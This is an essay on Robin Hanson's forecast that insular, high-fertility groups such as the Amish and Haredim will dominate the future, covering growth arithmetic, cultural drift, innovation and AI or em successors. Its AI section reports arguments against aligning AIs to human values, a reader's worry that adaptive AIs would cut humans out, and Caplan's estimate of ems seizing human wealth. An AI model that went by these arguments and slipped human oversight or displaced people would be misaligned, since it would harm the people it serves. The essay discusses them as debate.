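# Robin Hanson's argument that insular, high-fertility groups will inherit the future

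## Hanson's case that insular, high-fertility groups will dominate

Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who writes about the long-run future on his blog, Overcoming Bias. His university page, *Robin D. Hanson*, lists a doctorate in social science, master's degrees in physics and philosophy, and nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. Since about 2021 he has argued that world population will shrink for a long time and then grow again, mostly through small religious communities that have many children and keep most of them as members. His forecast assumes that neither human-level AI nor brain emulations (computer models of particular human brains, which he calls ems) arrive first.

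Hanson's usual examples are the Amish and the Haredim. The Amish are a Christian group living mostly in rural North America. According to MercatorNet's *One group of Americans has the highest fertility in the world*, they descend from followers of Jakob Ammann, who split from other Anabaptists in 1693, and each district keeps an *Ordnung*, a set of rules on dress, domestic life and work. The Haredim are strictly observant Jews, often called ultra-Orthodox, most of whom live in Israel and the United States.

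Fertility here means the average number of children a woman has. Hanson sometimes counts children per adult, which is half that number. Replacement level, about 2.1 children per woman, is the fertility that keeps a population constant without migration. The extra 0.1 mainly makes up for children who die young and for the slight surplus of boys at birth. Retention is the share of children raised in a group who stay in it as adults. Cultural selection occurs when some cultures become more common because they grow, survive or win imitators more than others do. Hanson uses the phrase "insular fertile subculture" for a group that has many children and limits outside influence enough to keep most of them.

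### From falling fertility to insular groups

Hanson's argument starts from a worldwide fall in fertility that he thinks is very hard to stop. France's sustained decline began in the late 1700s, other countries followed, and most of the world, including China and India, is now below replacement. In a podcast interview (The Jim Rutt Show, *Transcript of EP 213*), he predicts that Africa and Central Asia will follow as they get richer. The fall goes along with city life, weaker religion and longer schooling, especially for women. He doubts that contraception is the main cause, since fertility was falling long before modern methods existed, and the Amish and Haredim still have large families now that those methods are widely available.

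The reason wealth would lower fertility is less clear, and Hanson offers his explanation as a guess. He suggests that propertied families with fewer heirs could leave more to each child, so their children tended to rise in society. Over time the elite filled with people from small families, and everyone else, used to copying the elite, began having fewer children too. Mass media then spread the example much further, and he points to drops in fertility when radio spread in India and television in Brazil. Rutt objected that only about a fifth of American adults ever inherit anything, and that the median inheritance is around $10,000. Hanson replied that people copy elites even where the original reason has gone, and that long and expensive schooling now has much of the effect that property once had. He also said that his forecast doesn't depend on this theory, because the decline in fertility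 is observable whatever caused it.

The forecast does need the decline to last. Hanson's evidence that it will is mostly historical. Greek and Roman writers complained of low fertility among their elites, and Roman emperors issued edicts against it, but nothing worked. The American baby boom lasted only a decade or two. In *Bow To Our Future Overlords* he grants that a large enough payment per child would raise births, and that governments could borrow the money and let the children repay it as taxpayers. He also notes that the main change of the last half century is in how many women become mothers at all, which makes the problem seem almost easy to solve. But voters would have to approve the payments, and he expects them to balk because a real recovery would mean giving up some of what they value, such as late marriage, long schooling and equality between the sexes.

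In *The Insular Fertile Future*, the post in which he first set out the idea, Hanson estimated that if a population of seven billion halved every two generations, it would die out in roughly 1,600 years. His arithmetic is right. Getting from seven billion people to one takes 32.7 halvings, or about 65 generations, which is 1,635 years if a generation lasts 25 years. Starting from eight billion adds only a decade, so the rate of decline matters far more than the starting point. Halving every two generations makes each generation about 71% as large as the last, which corresponds to a fertility rate between 1.4 and 1.5 children per woman. At the rate of 0.83 that Rutt quoted for South Korea, the same calculation gives 600 to 650 years.

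Hanson used the figure to show that extinction was a distant risk, and he also thought it unlikely. Groups differ in how many children they have, and a group that keeps growing while everyone else shrinks will make up a larger share of each new generation. High fertility alone is a poor predictor of which groups can keep growing, because children can leave the group.

In his 2010 book *Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?*, the political scientist Eric Kaufmann had already used fertility and retention to forecast that religious people, especially fundamentalists, would become a larger share of humanity. A later review on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth*, shows how the forecast can fail. Religious families in Europe and the United States have had more children than secular ones for centuries, but the secular share of the population has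 still grown. Kaufmann expected American evangelicals, Hispanic Catholics and Mormons to gain, but fertility and retention have since fallen in all three groups.

Hanson thinks most people who worry about birth rates look for ways to encourage births and overlook how hard it is for any group to depart from world norms and remain different. Even nations with their own languages and schools have failed to do so, and their cultures have converged over the last few centuries. The Amish have succeeded through insularity, refusing things that bring members into regular contact with outsiders, such as cars, phones, the internet and outside schools. Hanson counts only a few such successes worldwide in several hundred years. He also expects the Amish refusal of modern technology to be less of a disadvantage in the future than it would be today, because he thinks innovation will nearly stop in a shrinking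 economy.

### The arithmetic of growth

Fertility and retention combine in a simple formula:

growth per generation = (children per woman ÷ 2) × retention

Dividing by two converts children per woman into children per adult, and multiplying by retention removes those who leave. The group grows if the result is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. The inputs in the table are illustrative. They include only children who survive to adulthood and assume a generation of 27 years.

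| Surviving children per woman | Retention | Growth per generation | Effect on the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 3.00 | doubles every 17 years |
| 6 | 85% | 2.55 | doubles every 20 years |
| 6 | 50% | 1.50 | doubles every 46 years |
| 4 | 85% | 1.70 | doubles every 35 years |
| 3 | 85% | 1.28 | doubles every 77 years |
| 3 | 60% | 0.90 | halves every 178 years |

The row with six children and 85% retention is close to the Amish figures in *The Amish have been breeding themselves for plainness* (2022), a blog post that gives five or more children per family, retention of 85% or more, and a population that doubles about every 20 years. The last row shows the case that worries Hanson, in which a group has three surviving children per woman, well above replacement, but shrinks because it loses four in ten of them. A group with six per woman can lose almost two thirds of them without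 shrinking.

Now set such a group beside a declining world. Take three million people, a round figure for the Amish and Haredim together, who double every 20 years, and eight billion others who halve every 50 years, the pace of Hanson's extinction estimate. These too are illustrative inputs. The two populations are equal when

3 million × 2^(t/20) = 8 billion × 2^(−t/50)

which gives t ≈ 163 years, with about 840 million people on each side. For a long time little seems to happen. After a century the small group has grown to 96 million and the others still number two billion. Total population reaches its low point after about 144 years, at roughly 1.5 billion, and then rises, which is the fall and recovery that Hanson predicts. The example leaves out the people who quit the group and join everyone else, but counting them delays the crossing by only a few years.

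The starting size hardly matters, since doubling it from three million to six million brings the crossing forward by only 14 years. The group would also catch up if the rest of the world didn't shrink, taking about 228 years if the others stayed at eight billion. The doubling time matters more. Lengthening it from 20 years to 30 delays the crossing from 163 years to 213. A group that shrank at the rate in the table's last row would still overtake the others, because they shrink faster, but only after about 790 years, with fewer than 140,000 people on each side and total numbers still falling. The arithmetic is sound, but the forecast depends almost entirely on the group's growth rate staying high for eight doublings in a row, while the group grows from a small minority into half of humanity.

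### From a guess to a default forecast

Hanson came to this view slowly. In *Bow To Our Future Overlords*, he recalls guessing that fertility was the biggest problem thirteen years before writing it, and guessing that insular fertile subcultures would end the decline two years before writing it. The earlier guess is apparently "Fertility: The Big Problem", a 2010 post reprinted in *Our Past*, an online collection of his early posts. These intervals put *Bow To Our Future Overlords* in about 2023 and *The Insular Fertile Future* in about 2021.

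In his 2021 post, Hanson is unsure whether the Amish are insular enough to keep growing, a point central to his later argument. He lists them with Mennonites, Mormons and Orthodox Jews as groups that keep their fertility high while staying closely connected to the dominant culture, meaning the norms and status markers that elites share across most of the world. So many of their young people leave, he writes, that it isn't obvious these groups can sustain net growth for long. He expects the winners to be more insular groups, perhaps ones that do not exist yet. Two years later, he uses the Amish as his model, citing more than a century of doubling every two decades, and says that they and a few other groups are now insular enough.

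In between, by his own account, he came to believe that a shrinking economy would nearly halt innovation. That made low fertility seem more serious, and he began to read and talk about it a great deal. Around the same time, he wrote that he had "recently come to estimate" a fall lasting several centuries, and that he was watching documentaries about such communities to learn what set them apart. The blogger Kevin Drum quotes this passage in *I don't think the Amish are the future of America*. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, which seems to belong to the same period, Hanson admits that he used to mock science fiction in which technology stands still and breakaway groups beat the wider world. His "default vision" of the future is now a decline that starts in about 40 years and ends with the growth of insular groups.

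Hanson treats this outcome as a default, not a confident prediction. In *Our Big Oops*, a later essay, he calls the rise of the Amish or Haredim over a few centuries a "straightforward projection" of current trends. When a reader objected that this was naive, Hanson replied that he had chosen the phrase to signal that it was. He thought the scenario was more likely than any other specific one people could describe, but still not very likely.

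### Cultural drift

By then Hanson had turned from the fall in fertility to its cause. In the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he says he could name about half a dozen cultural trends that lower fertility, and he wanted to know why so many were doing so at once. He argues that the process that used to keep cultures functional has broken down.

Hanson thinks culture evolves by natural selection, as genes do, except that people inherit habits from many others besides their parents. Some habits can vary from person to person, and selection among individuals can improve those. But a whole society shares its marriage customs, law and basic moral norms, so these improve only when societies with better ones outlast or absorb societies with worse ones. Selection among societies works well when there are many separate cultures, when bad customs are quickly fatal,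 when circumstances change slowly, and when people are reluctant to alter what they inherited. Hanson thinks the world of 1700 met all these conditions. It held hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures of about a thousand people each, living close to famine, war and disease and trying to do things as their parents had.

Since then nation-building has merged those cultures into one or two hundred, and in the last century the elites of those nations have come close to sharing a single culture. Wealth and peace mean that cultures seldom die, circumstances change fast, and people admire reformers who change norms on purpose. Norms keep changing, but little removes the harmful changes. Hanson calls this cultural drift. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, recorded in spring 2024, he defines it as change that comes neither from selection nor from some older evolved program for responding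 to circumstances. He thinks falling fertility is the easiest example to see, because a culture whose members do not replace themselves is becoming less adaptive. His critics dispute the meaning of "adaptive".

Hanson takes his evidence largely from companies, because there are many of them and they fail often. He says corporate cultures tend to decay even though managers can fire people and could make fortunes by stopping the decay. In his view, industries improve mostly when better firms replace worse ones. If managers with that much power usually fail, nobody should expect a world culture with no manager to do better. The analogy is suggestive, but Hanson concedes that large cultures are harder to study and that there is less data on them.

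The fertility decline is hard to describe as drift, because random change ought to raise fertility in some places and lower it in others, and Hanson's own evidence is that it has fallen nearly everywhere. *Our Big Oops* partly answers this by suggesting that rich people may be reverting to the attitudes of foragers, with more leisure, travel and promiscuity and less religion, self-control and fertility. That would explain the common direction, but much of the explanation would then be wealth rather than drift, and drift would explain why nothing corrects the trend.

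The growth arithmetic holds whichever account is right, since it depends only on how fast each population grows or shrinks. Hanson uses cultural drift to argue that the dominant culture won't correct itself before the insular groups outnumber it. He expects the descendants of the Amish or Haredim to drift too, once they have filled the world, grown rich and peaceful, and formed a monoculture of their own. Hanson was still working on the problem in October 2026, when he introduced a post called "Directed Culture Trials" by warning that civilizations may keep falling and rising indefinitely.

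### Tribes and factions

A 2026 post, *Remake or Replace Tribes*, restates the theory in terms of two kinds of group, tribes and factions. Members of a tribe deal mostly with one another and have their own moral norms and status markers. Members of a faction mix with outsiders and share the norms of the larger tribe around them, however much they differ in food, dress, language or politics. Hanson says the distinction is one of degree. He argues that the modern world celebrates factions and crushes tribes, although selection among tribes shaped moral norms in the past.

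The Amish and Haredim are tribes by this test, and Hanson calls them that. They give up many of the gains of belonging to the wider world to keep their own standards, so he thinks their descendants are the most likely to replace the dominant culture. He contrasts them with enthusiasts for "network states", new political communities that begin online, who say they want cultural variety but will not give up nearly as much for it. Hanson seems to have settled on this vocabulary late. He titled a post "Fertile Factions" in May 2023, judging by the posts around it, but on his later definitions a group that mixed freely enough to count as a faction would have trouble keeping its fertility high.

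### What Hanson advises

Hanson's first proposal, in *The Insular Fertile Future*, was that the dominant culture should produce fertile subcultures that inherit most of its values but experiment with mating, gender and parenting. They would need to be insular only in those areas. He offered swinging, polyamory and home schooling as signs that such offshoots are possible. These examples show that people will form such subcultures, but he gave no evidence that the people who do so have more children. He also doubted that the dominant culture would tolerate enough variety for the plan to work.

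By 2026 he was listing larger remedies, though he called them all long shots. The world might raise the status of tribes and let them differ on matters as basic as democracy and gender equality. It might keep a single culture and govern how its norms change, for instance through futarchy, his scheme for using betting markets to predict the results of policies and choose among them. Or it might let profit-seeking firms run much more of life, since their cultures still face strong selection.

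If all that fails, *Bow To Our Future Overlords* advises getting along with the likely heirs. While the Amish and groups like them are small, a declining but powerful civilization could force its schools and customs on them, and their fertility might then fall to match everyone else's. Hanson warns against this because it could remove the people most likely to prevent extinction.

He also wants the present civilization to prepare what it hopes to pass on. Medieval monks decided which Roman works to copy, and probably discarded valuable ones that offended them. To avoid similar losses, Hanson suggests picking out knowledge that the future majority would value by its own standards, separating it from whatever that majority would dislike, and dividing it into simple pieces small enough to try one at a time. Economists, for example, could separate what they know about reaching goals in general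 from what they know about reaching the goals of modern societies. He advises against slipping in democracy or self-expression with the useful material, since the recipients would notice and might then distrust the rest.

It is uncertain how much would be lost without such efforts. Hanson fears for truth-seeking, which he holds sacred. His interviewer replied in *Considerations on Cultural Drift* that truth-seeking is probably too useful for any society to abandon, and that the Amish seem easy enough to live beside. Hanson is more pessimistic. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, he compares the world to a cruise ship heading for an iceberg, whose passengers can try to persuade the officers to turn or leave in a lifeboat with a few fanatics. He could, correspondingly, join a coalition of elites prestigious enough to change world culture or convince an insular group to accept him as a loyal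 member, but he thinks neither is at all likely.

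## AI and brain emulations as rival successors

Hanson expects insular groups to win only if certain technologies don't arrive in time. In *Bow To Our Future Overlords* he names two that could keep the economy from shrinking: "full AGI", meaning AI with the whole range of human abilities, and an end to aging. AI could do the work of the missing people. Ending aging would help because a population shrinks only when deaths outnumber births. At 1.48 children per woman, each generation is about 70% as large as the last, so if nobody died, the population would still grow toward about 3.4 times the size of its first generation.

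Hanson has written most about ems. In his 2016 book, *The Age of Em*, he describes training an em for a job and copying it a million times. He expected cheap ems within perhaps a century and thought they would then take most jobs. On The Jim Rutt Show, he explained that factories could make ems far faster than families can raise children, so the em population would grow fast enough to push wages down to near subsistence. For the book, he settled on an economy that doubles every month. If ems multiplied at that pace, a million of them would become eight billion in 13 months, whereas the three million Amish and Haredim in the earlier example needed 163 years to equal the rest of the population.

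### Why innovation would halt

Hanson thinks a shrinking economy will stop producing new technologies, so AI and brain emulations would have to be developed before innovation stops. He argues in *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate* that most growth comes from innovation, not from adding workers or machines. People try the easiest and most rewarding ideas first, which leaves harder ones for later, but a richer and better-informed world can also pursue more ideas. Because growth has been roughly exponential for a long time, he concludes that these two effects have roughly cancelled out. They would no longer do so in a shrinking economy, because the easy ideas would still be gone and the world would have fewer resources for the hard ones. If the economy fell to 40% of its peak, he would expect at most 40% as many innovations a year.

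Hanson doesn't expect innovation to recover until the economy has regained its old size. In the earlier example, world population takes about 226 years to return to eight billion. The wait would be longer if the new majority had lost the habit of inventing.

Hanson also expects firms to lose economies of scale. As markets shrink, companies would gain less from expensive factories that make each unit cheaply, and more from cheaper factories with higher unit costs. Owners who now replace complex systems every so often would instead repair them at rising cost or abandon them. He allows for some gains, since a smaller population would inherit more capital per head and suffer less congestion. But it would also be older, with more retired people to support.

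Hanson thinks the Amish can safely refuse new technology because he expects innovation to stop. While others innovate, a group that rejects new inventions falls further behind each year, and once innovation stops, the gap stops growing. It doesn't close, though, because other societies keep the technology they already have, such as tractors. Hanson responds that large-scale production will decay too, which would remove part of their advantage. He admits that Amish-like groups would have trouble running a whole economy and defending themselves.

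### Growth models with a falling population

Readers of the post objected that 40% of the old rate is a slowdown and not a halt. Hanson replied with a model from the economist Charles Jones, which he summarizes in two equations:

Y = A^a × N

dA/dt = k × N^b × A^c

Y is world output, A is the level of technology, N is population, and a, b, c and k are constants. In the second equation, the pace of new technology depends on how many people there are and how much they already know. Jones shows that if population falls exponentially, the growth rate of technology approaches zero and output per person levels off.

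How high it levels off depends on the constants. If population shrinks at rate n, technology starts out growing at rate g, and c is below 1, the solution is

final A ÷ starting A = [1 + (1 − c) × g ÷ (b × n)]^(1 ÷ (1 − c))

If technology is growing by 2% a year when the decline begins, population halves every 60 years, and a and b are both 1, then output per person ends up 2.7 times as high as it started when c = 0. The figure rises to 5.6 as c approaches 1, which means that existing knowledge helps more with new discoveries. Hanson is therefore right that only a limited amount of innovation remains, though it never quite stops, as his readers say. The outcome is also much milder than his language suggests, because nobody in the model gets poorer. Living standards could fall only through lost economies of scale, which Jones's equations leave out.

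The equations also assume that a fixed share of people look for new ideas. Doubling that share would offset one halving of the population, or 60 years of decline at the rate above. Raising it tenfold would keep research effort level for about 200 years, longer than the insular groups in the earlier example needed to catch up. Few enough people are researchers today that a tenfold increase is arithmetically possible. A reader of the follow-up post *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* argued similarly that with much better institutional support, even a world with a tenth as many people could innovate more than this one. Hanson doubts it because firms and governments have long tried to promote innovation locally, with little success.

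The economics of long population decline is still young. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) called their September working paper on a shrinking world *Terra Incognita*.

AI that does research would change the result. If N in the second equation includes AI researchers whose number grows by 3% a year, then with b = 1 and c = 0, technology eventually grows by 3% a year too, however few people are left. Automating research alone would be enough if new ideas come mainly from researchers. But Hanson ties innovation to the size of the whole economy, and on that view machines would have to replace workers nearly everywhere. He also extends Jones's model to several inputs and finds that an exponential fall in any one of them can be enough to halt innovation, if firms keep the returns on the others constant. A job that only people could do might therefore still hold back innovation as the population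 falls.

### Whether AI arrives in time

In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, Hanson estimates how much innovation the world has left. He assumes that the economy grows as usual for 30 years and then shrinks forever, and that innovation is proportional to output. An economy that halves every H years produces a finite total from then on. An economy that doubles every D years would produce the same total in

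T = D × log₂(1 + H ÷ D) years

so the world can expect 30 + T more years' worth of innovation, measured at the recent pace. With D at 23.9 years, his recent average for the world economy, the results are as follows.

| Fertility during the decline | Population halves every | Innovation left |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 30 years | 58 years' worth |
| 1.48 | 60 years | 73 years' worth |
| 1.77 | 120 years | 92 years' worth |

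Hanson gives 1.68 as the fertility in the last row, which seems to be a slip. His other two figures assume a replacement level of 2.1, and on that basis a fertility of 1.68 halves the population every 93 years and leaves about 85 years' worth of innovation. The correction barely changes his conclusion that the world will get less than another century of innovation, and perhaps only half a century. Life extension and artificial wombs would also have to be developed within that time. He thought reaching human-level AI by then would be "quite a challenge", and that policies to slow AI would make it harder.

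His doubts about AI timing go back further. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he argued that nobody knows how much research human-level AI still needs, so there was no good reason to think it was only five years away. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he wrote that AI was "at least decades" from replacing people in most job tasks. He expected the economy to start doubling every few months or faster, but only "sometime in the next few centuries", as quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*. *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It* lists human-level AI and much longer lives among the "off chances" that might prevent the decline.

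Counting from about 2023, Hanson's estimates put the population peak 30 years away, in the early 2050s, and the economic decline 40 years away, in the early 2060s.

AI could arrive somewhat after those dates and still be in time. An economy that halves every 60 years is still at 71% of its peak size 30 years after the peak. In Hanson's middle case, the world would have used only about 26 of its 73 years' worth of innovation by 2050.

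It may also come much earlier. In *AI #195*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought in November that superintelligent AI researchers, or even AIs able to do all remote work, might arrive within a year if trends continued and nobody slowed down, though he added that they might not. One blogger's guess is weak evidence, but Hanson's deadline is decades away, and AIs that arrived twenty years later than Mowshowitz guessed would still come before the population peak. Remote work excludes physical jobs, though, and a shrinking population would need machines to do those too.

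In Info-Tech's *Robin Hanson*, an interview recorded about ten years after his book came out, Hanson said he had come to fear, and maybe even expect, that the em future would arrive later than he had hoped. He has not clearly moved his forecast earlier.

### Markets as a cure for cultural drift

Hanson's view of what AI would do if it came in time has changed more. In a 2026 post, *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he writes that he is "a bit more optimistic" about solving cultural drift if human-level AI or brain emulations arrive before the present civilization falls. He gives no new date and doesn't call AI more likely than before.

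Hanson argues that competition between firms is one of the few strong forms of cultural selection left. Most people don't want markets to control much more of human life, so he sees little chance of using it to select human norms. But people seem more willing to let markets control the world of AIs. He doesn't spell out how this selection would work, though his account of corporate culture suggests a process. Thousands of firms might run AIs with different habits of cooperation, honesty and deference. Firms whose AIs worked well together would earn more and run more copies, while the rest would lose money and shut theirs down. Without anybody starving, bad norms would then disappear quickly, as they once did among peasant villages.

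Hanson thinks people could block this by loving AIs too much and giving them rights and protections, including the kind of protection from market competition that people now enjoy. They could also block it by hating AIs too much. If they feared that free AIs would kill everyone, they might pass laws requiring developers to align AIs, which he describes as enslaving AI to human culture. An AI that had to follow a drifting culture would drift along with it. He hopes people will see AIs as "neither sacred nor Satanic" and muddle through.

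Even if the plan worked, it would cure drift only among AIs. People would keep their current norms and low birth rates unless they began copying the AIs. The plan is therefore a way for civilization to keep growing while humans become a smaller part of it. One reader asked why anyone would want more adaptive AI cultures when "the obvious adaptation would be to cut us out of the loop altogether". Human customers might keep AIs useful to people for a while, since a firm that ignored its buyers would fail. That protection would weaken as AIs came to own more and trade mostly with one another. Alignment laws, which Hanson wants to avoid, are one of the few things that might preserve it.

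### AI heirs and Amish heirs

Hanson is calmer than most people about humans being replaced. He told Info-Tech that industrialists replaced farmers as farmers had replaced foragers, and that he expects a more capable kind of being to dominate in the same way. He doesn't much mind whether future beings share his values. He wants the future to be large and capable, and full of lives about as meaningful to those who live them as human lives have been.

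Hanson also thinks AIs would be humanity's descendants. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* he defines a person's "genes" as whatever shapes the behavior of that person and their descendants, and argues that for at least ten thousand years most of these genes have been in culture, not DNA. In his view, people are now building AIs to express and value things such as laughter, friendship, music, law, democracy and liberty, and those AIs will pass these things on to the AIs they help build. He thinks fighting one's descendants for being strange is an evolutionary mistake, and compares it to forbidding anyone to leave Earth because people in space might one day outnumber those who stayed.

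The Amish-like groups that inherit the future in Hanson's other forecast would be biological descendants of people alive today, but he expects them to discard much of modern culture. In *Bow To Our Future Overlords*, he worries about cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, because he doubts that such a society would maintain the technology or care for the patients. By his definition of descent, an AI that valued democracy and free inquiry might be more closely related to a modern professor than an Amish farmer would be.

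That comparison depends on when one makes it. The first human-level AIs may well resemble the culture that trained them, but Hanson wants markets to reshape AI cultures and objects to laws that would hold them to human values. After many rounds of selection, AIs would keep laughter or democracy only if AIs that had them earned more. An Amish-like society would start further from the dominant culture, but its members would still have human bodies, families and childhoods. Hanson would probably reply that change on this scale is coming anyway. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, he argues that even without AI, people's descendants would eventually have very different values and styles of thought. He opens another post, "To Imagine AI, Imagine No AI", by asking readers to imagine a future in which humanity has permanently prevented any AI that might take control.

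Hanson suspects that much of the fear of AI is a dislike of outsiders. Joe Carlsmith's essay *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* quotes him as saying that the best single explanation for disagreement about AI risk is that "some of us 'other' the AIs more". Carlsmith takes seriously the danger that people will try to control AIs too tightly. Hanson wrote about the theme again in September 2026, in a post called "Don't Other AIs".

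The charge doesn't settle whether AIs are descendants, because a person can wish AIs well and still not count them as kin.

The economist Bryan Caplan objects to counting ems as descendants. In a 2016 review of *The Age of Em* on Econlib, he wrote that "descendants" means biological humans to him and, he thought, to almost everyone else. Hanson treats ems as fully human and says very little about the lives of ordinary people in their world. Caplan calls this a philosophical position presented as social science, and says a neutral book would have given half its pages to the biological humans. Hanson can define descent by culture, but parents who hope for grandchildren have no reason to accept that definition. Caplan's objection is harder to answer for AIs in general than for ems, because an em begins as a copy of a particular person's mind.

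Some people welcome artificial successors for a different reason. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to get it. Their case would rest on the AIs' happiness, so it wouldn't matter whether the AIs had inherited anything from people.

Caplan also doubts that humans would be safe. Hanson hopes that they would live as wealthy retirees, since they would own the land, shares and patents from which the em economy grew, and ems would depend on the same laws that protected that property. Caplan answers that ems would live through millennia in a single human year. He calculates that if each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of seizing human wealth, the chance would be around 40% per human year. That implies about a hundred em generations a year, and at the same rate the chance would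 pass 90% within five years. The calculation assumes that every generation poses the same independent risk, but a legal order that had lasted for a thousand em years might be safer than a new one. In another Econlib post (2016), however, Caplan argues that ems would soon develop a separate identity and that the risk of conflict would probably rise.

Hanson doesn't expect brain emulations ("ems") to pose a serious threat, because employers would choose the most docile and hard-working people to copy. He even hopes that the age of em comes, though he considers it "astronomically unlikely". If docility does protect people, that is because owners select for it, and the market-driven AI cultures Hanson describes would keep it only while it was profitable.

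If people survive as retirees, Hanson's two forecasts could both come true. AIs would run the economy, while human groups would still differ in their birth rates and in how many of their children stay in the group. The Amish and Haredim could keep doubling while other populations declined, and eventually make up most of humanity without ever controlling the world.

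## Objections to the selection logic

Many of Hanson's readers accept the growth arithmetic but doubt that it describes how cultures compete. Cultures also win converts, borrow from one another and split, so a culture can fall behind in births for a long time without disappearing.

### What "adaptive" means

Hanson's theory of cultural drift depends on the word "adaptive", and readers have pressed him to define it. Under one of his 2026 posts, a reader complained that biologists define the word in terms of DNA and generations, and that culture has neither. If an adaptive culture is simply one that spreads, the reader added, then the old peasant cultures weren't adaptive, because modern culture replaced them. Hanson answered that biology has a definition that doesn't mention DNA. When the reader asked for it, he linked to a ChatGPT conversation with several versions, most of which defined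 a trait as adaptive if it makes the lineage carrying it more common over time. The reader then asked whether "lineage" meant the culture or the descendants of the people who hold it. The distinction matters for a norm that lowers fertility but spreads anyway because so many people imitate it.

The dominant culture has been able to grow by conversion even when its members have too few children to replace themselves. Suppose they have 1.4 children per woman, all of whom stay in the culture, and every 100 adults convert 40 outsiders per generation. Each 100 adults are then succeeded by 70 children and 40 converts, so the culture grows by 10% a generation while its members' family lines shrink. The culture is maladaptive if one counts its members' descendants, but adaptive if one counts everyone who adopts it.

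Hanson is right that natural selection needs only things that copy themselves with some variation and differ in how many copies they leave. He applies this to culture in *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*. But by that logic, someone who adopts a culture by imitation counts as much as a child born into it, so low fertility alone can't make a culture maladaptive.

Elsewhere Hanson seems to judge cultures by how many descendants they leave. When another reader asked what standard he used, he replied that people are biological, and that without adaptive behavior a person's lineage soon ends. In *Fertile Factions* he accepts descent through either genes or memes (pieces of culture that pass from mind to mind). Since he also counts AIs as descendants, a culture with few children and a great many AIs might be doing very well by that standard.

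One commenter argues that memes are outcompeting genes for human time and energy. On this view, cultural evolution is as strong as ever, and low fertility resembles the harm a parasite does to its host. Hanson replied that the larger process of cultural evolution restrained such memes until people weakened it centuries ago.

Hanson's best defense is that the two meanings of "adaptive", gaining members and leaving descendants, give different results only while there are outsiders left to convert. Once nearly everybody belongs to the dominant culture, it can grow only through births, and with fertility below replacement it shrinks by either measure. Calling it maladaptive is therefore a forecast, since it has so far been enormously successful at gaining members. The forecast would be wrong if the insular groups kept supplying it with converts.

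### Leavers

One reader suggested that the dominant culture might live on as a parasite, drawing people away from fertile subcultures. Another imagined a lasting balance in which Amish parents keep raising children who then switch to a low-fertility culture. A simple model shows how large such a culture could be. Let I be the number of people in the insular group and M the number in the mainstream:

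dI/dt = g × I

dM/dt = d × I − m × M

The insular group grows at rate g after losing members at rate d, and the mainstream would shrink at rate m if nobody joined it. Eventually the leavers make the mainstream grow as fast as the insular group. For that to happen, d × I must equal (g + m) × M, so the ratio of mainstream to insular people settles at

M ÷ I = d ÷ (g + m)

The table assumes six surviving children per woman, generations of 27 years and a mainstream that would halve every 50 years. Before losses, the insular group grows by ln 3 ÷ 27, or about 4.1% a year. If R is retention, the annual loss rate d is −ln R ÷ 27, and the net growth rate g is 4.1% minus d. The insular group again starts at three million and the mainstream at eight billion.

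| Retention | Insular group doubles every | The two groups are equal after | Mainstream's final share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 18 years | 151 years | 3% |
| 85% | 20 years | 165 years | 11% |
| 70% | 25 years | 200 years | 24% |
| 50% | 46 years | 349 years | 47% |
| 33⅓% | never | never | 75% |

Below one-third retention the insular group shrinks, and the mainstream eventually shrinks too, because it has no other source of growth.

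The model assumes that all the rates stay constant, that nobody joins the insular group, and that leavers adopt mainstream fertility at once. If leavers kept having somewhat larger families, the mainstream's share would be higher. The model also assumes that people leave at a steady rate throughout life. If everyone who left did so before having children, and the model counted only adults, generation by generation, the mainstream's share would be about 19% at 85% retention and 65% at 50%. The model's percentages are therefore only rough estimates.

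World population still falls and recovers, as Hanson predicts, whenever retention is above one-third. But even at 85% retention, the dominant culture doesn't vanish. It becomes a minority that doubles every 20 years, as the insular group does. The people leaving the insular group each year would equal nearly 5% of the dominant culture's members, and almost everyone in that culture would have insular ancestors. Whether it was still the same culture would depend on how completely the newcomers gave up what they had grown up with.

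Hanson could reply that selection also acts on retention. A group that keeps 95% of its children outgrows one that keeps 85%, so average retention should rise and fewer people should leave. This is correct, but the process is slow. With equal fertility, the first group would take about 170 years to double in size relative to the second.

### Genetic and cultural inheritance of fertility

Mainstream fertility might also recover without help from leavers. People from large families tend to have more children, so they should make up a growing share of each generation. Parents can pass on this tendency through genes or upbringing.

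Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, model the genetic version. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that comes from genetic differences. Twin and family studies in countries that have already shifted to small families mostly put it between 0.2 and 0.4 for fertility, and Collins and Page use 0.3. The United Nations assumes that fertility in such countries fluctuates around a long-term average. They replace that assumption with an equation from animal and plant breeding:

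change in fertility per generation = h² × (θ − f)

Here h² is heritability, f is the average number of children per woman, and θ is the number of children in the average child's family. θ is larger than f because large families contain more children. If half of all women have four children and half have none, the average woman has two, but every child grows up in a family of four. Collins and Page assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for counts of independent random events, which makes θ equal to f + 1. Under the equation, fertility therefore rises by 0.3 children per woman in every generation, whatever its starting level.

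With this effect included, the median forecast for fertility in 2100 is 2.21 children per woman worldwide and 2.46 in Europe, against 1.82 and 1.83 under the United Nations method. World population reaches 12.4 billion instead of 11.3 billion. The mainstream in the model above has about 1.44 children per woman, and on these assumptions it would return to replacement level in a little over two generations. Hanson's long decline would hardly have begun, and the insular groups would have to outgrow a population that was growing too. In 2021 Hanson saw only a faint hope that genetic evolution might be fast enough.

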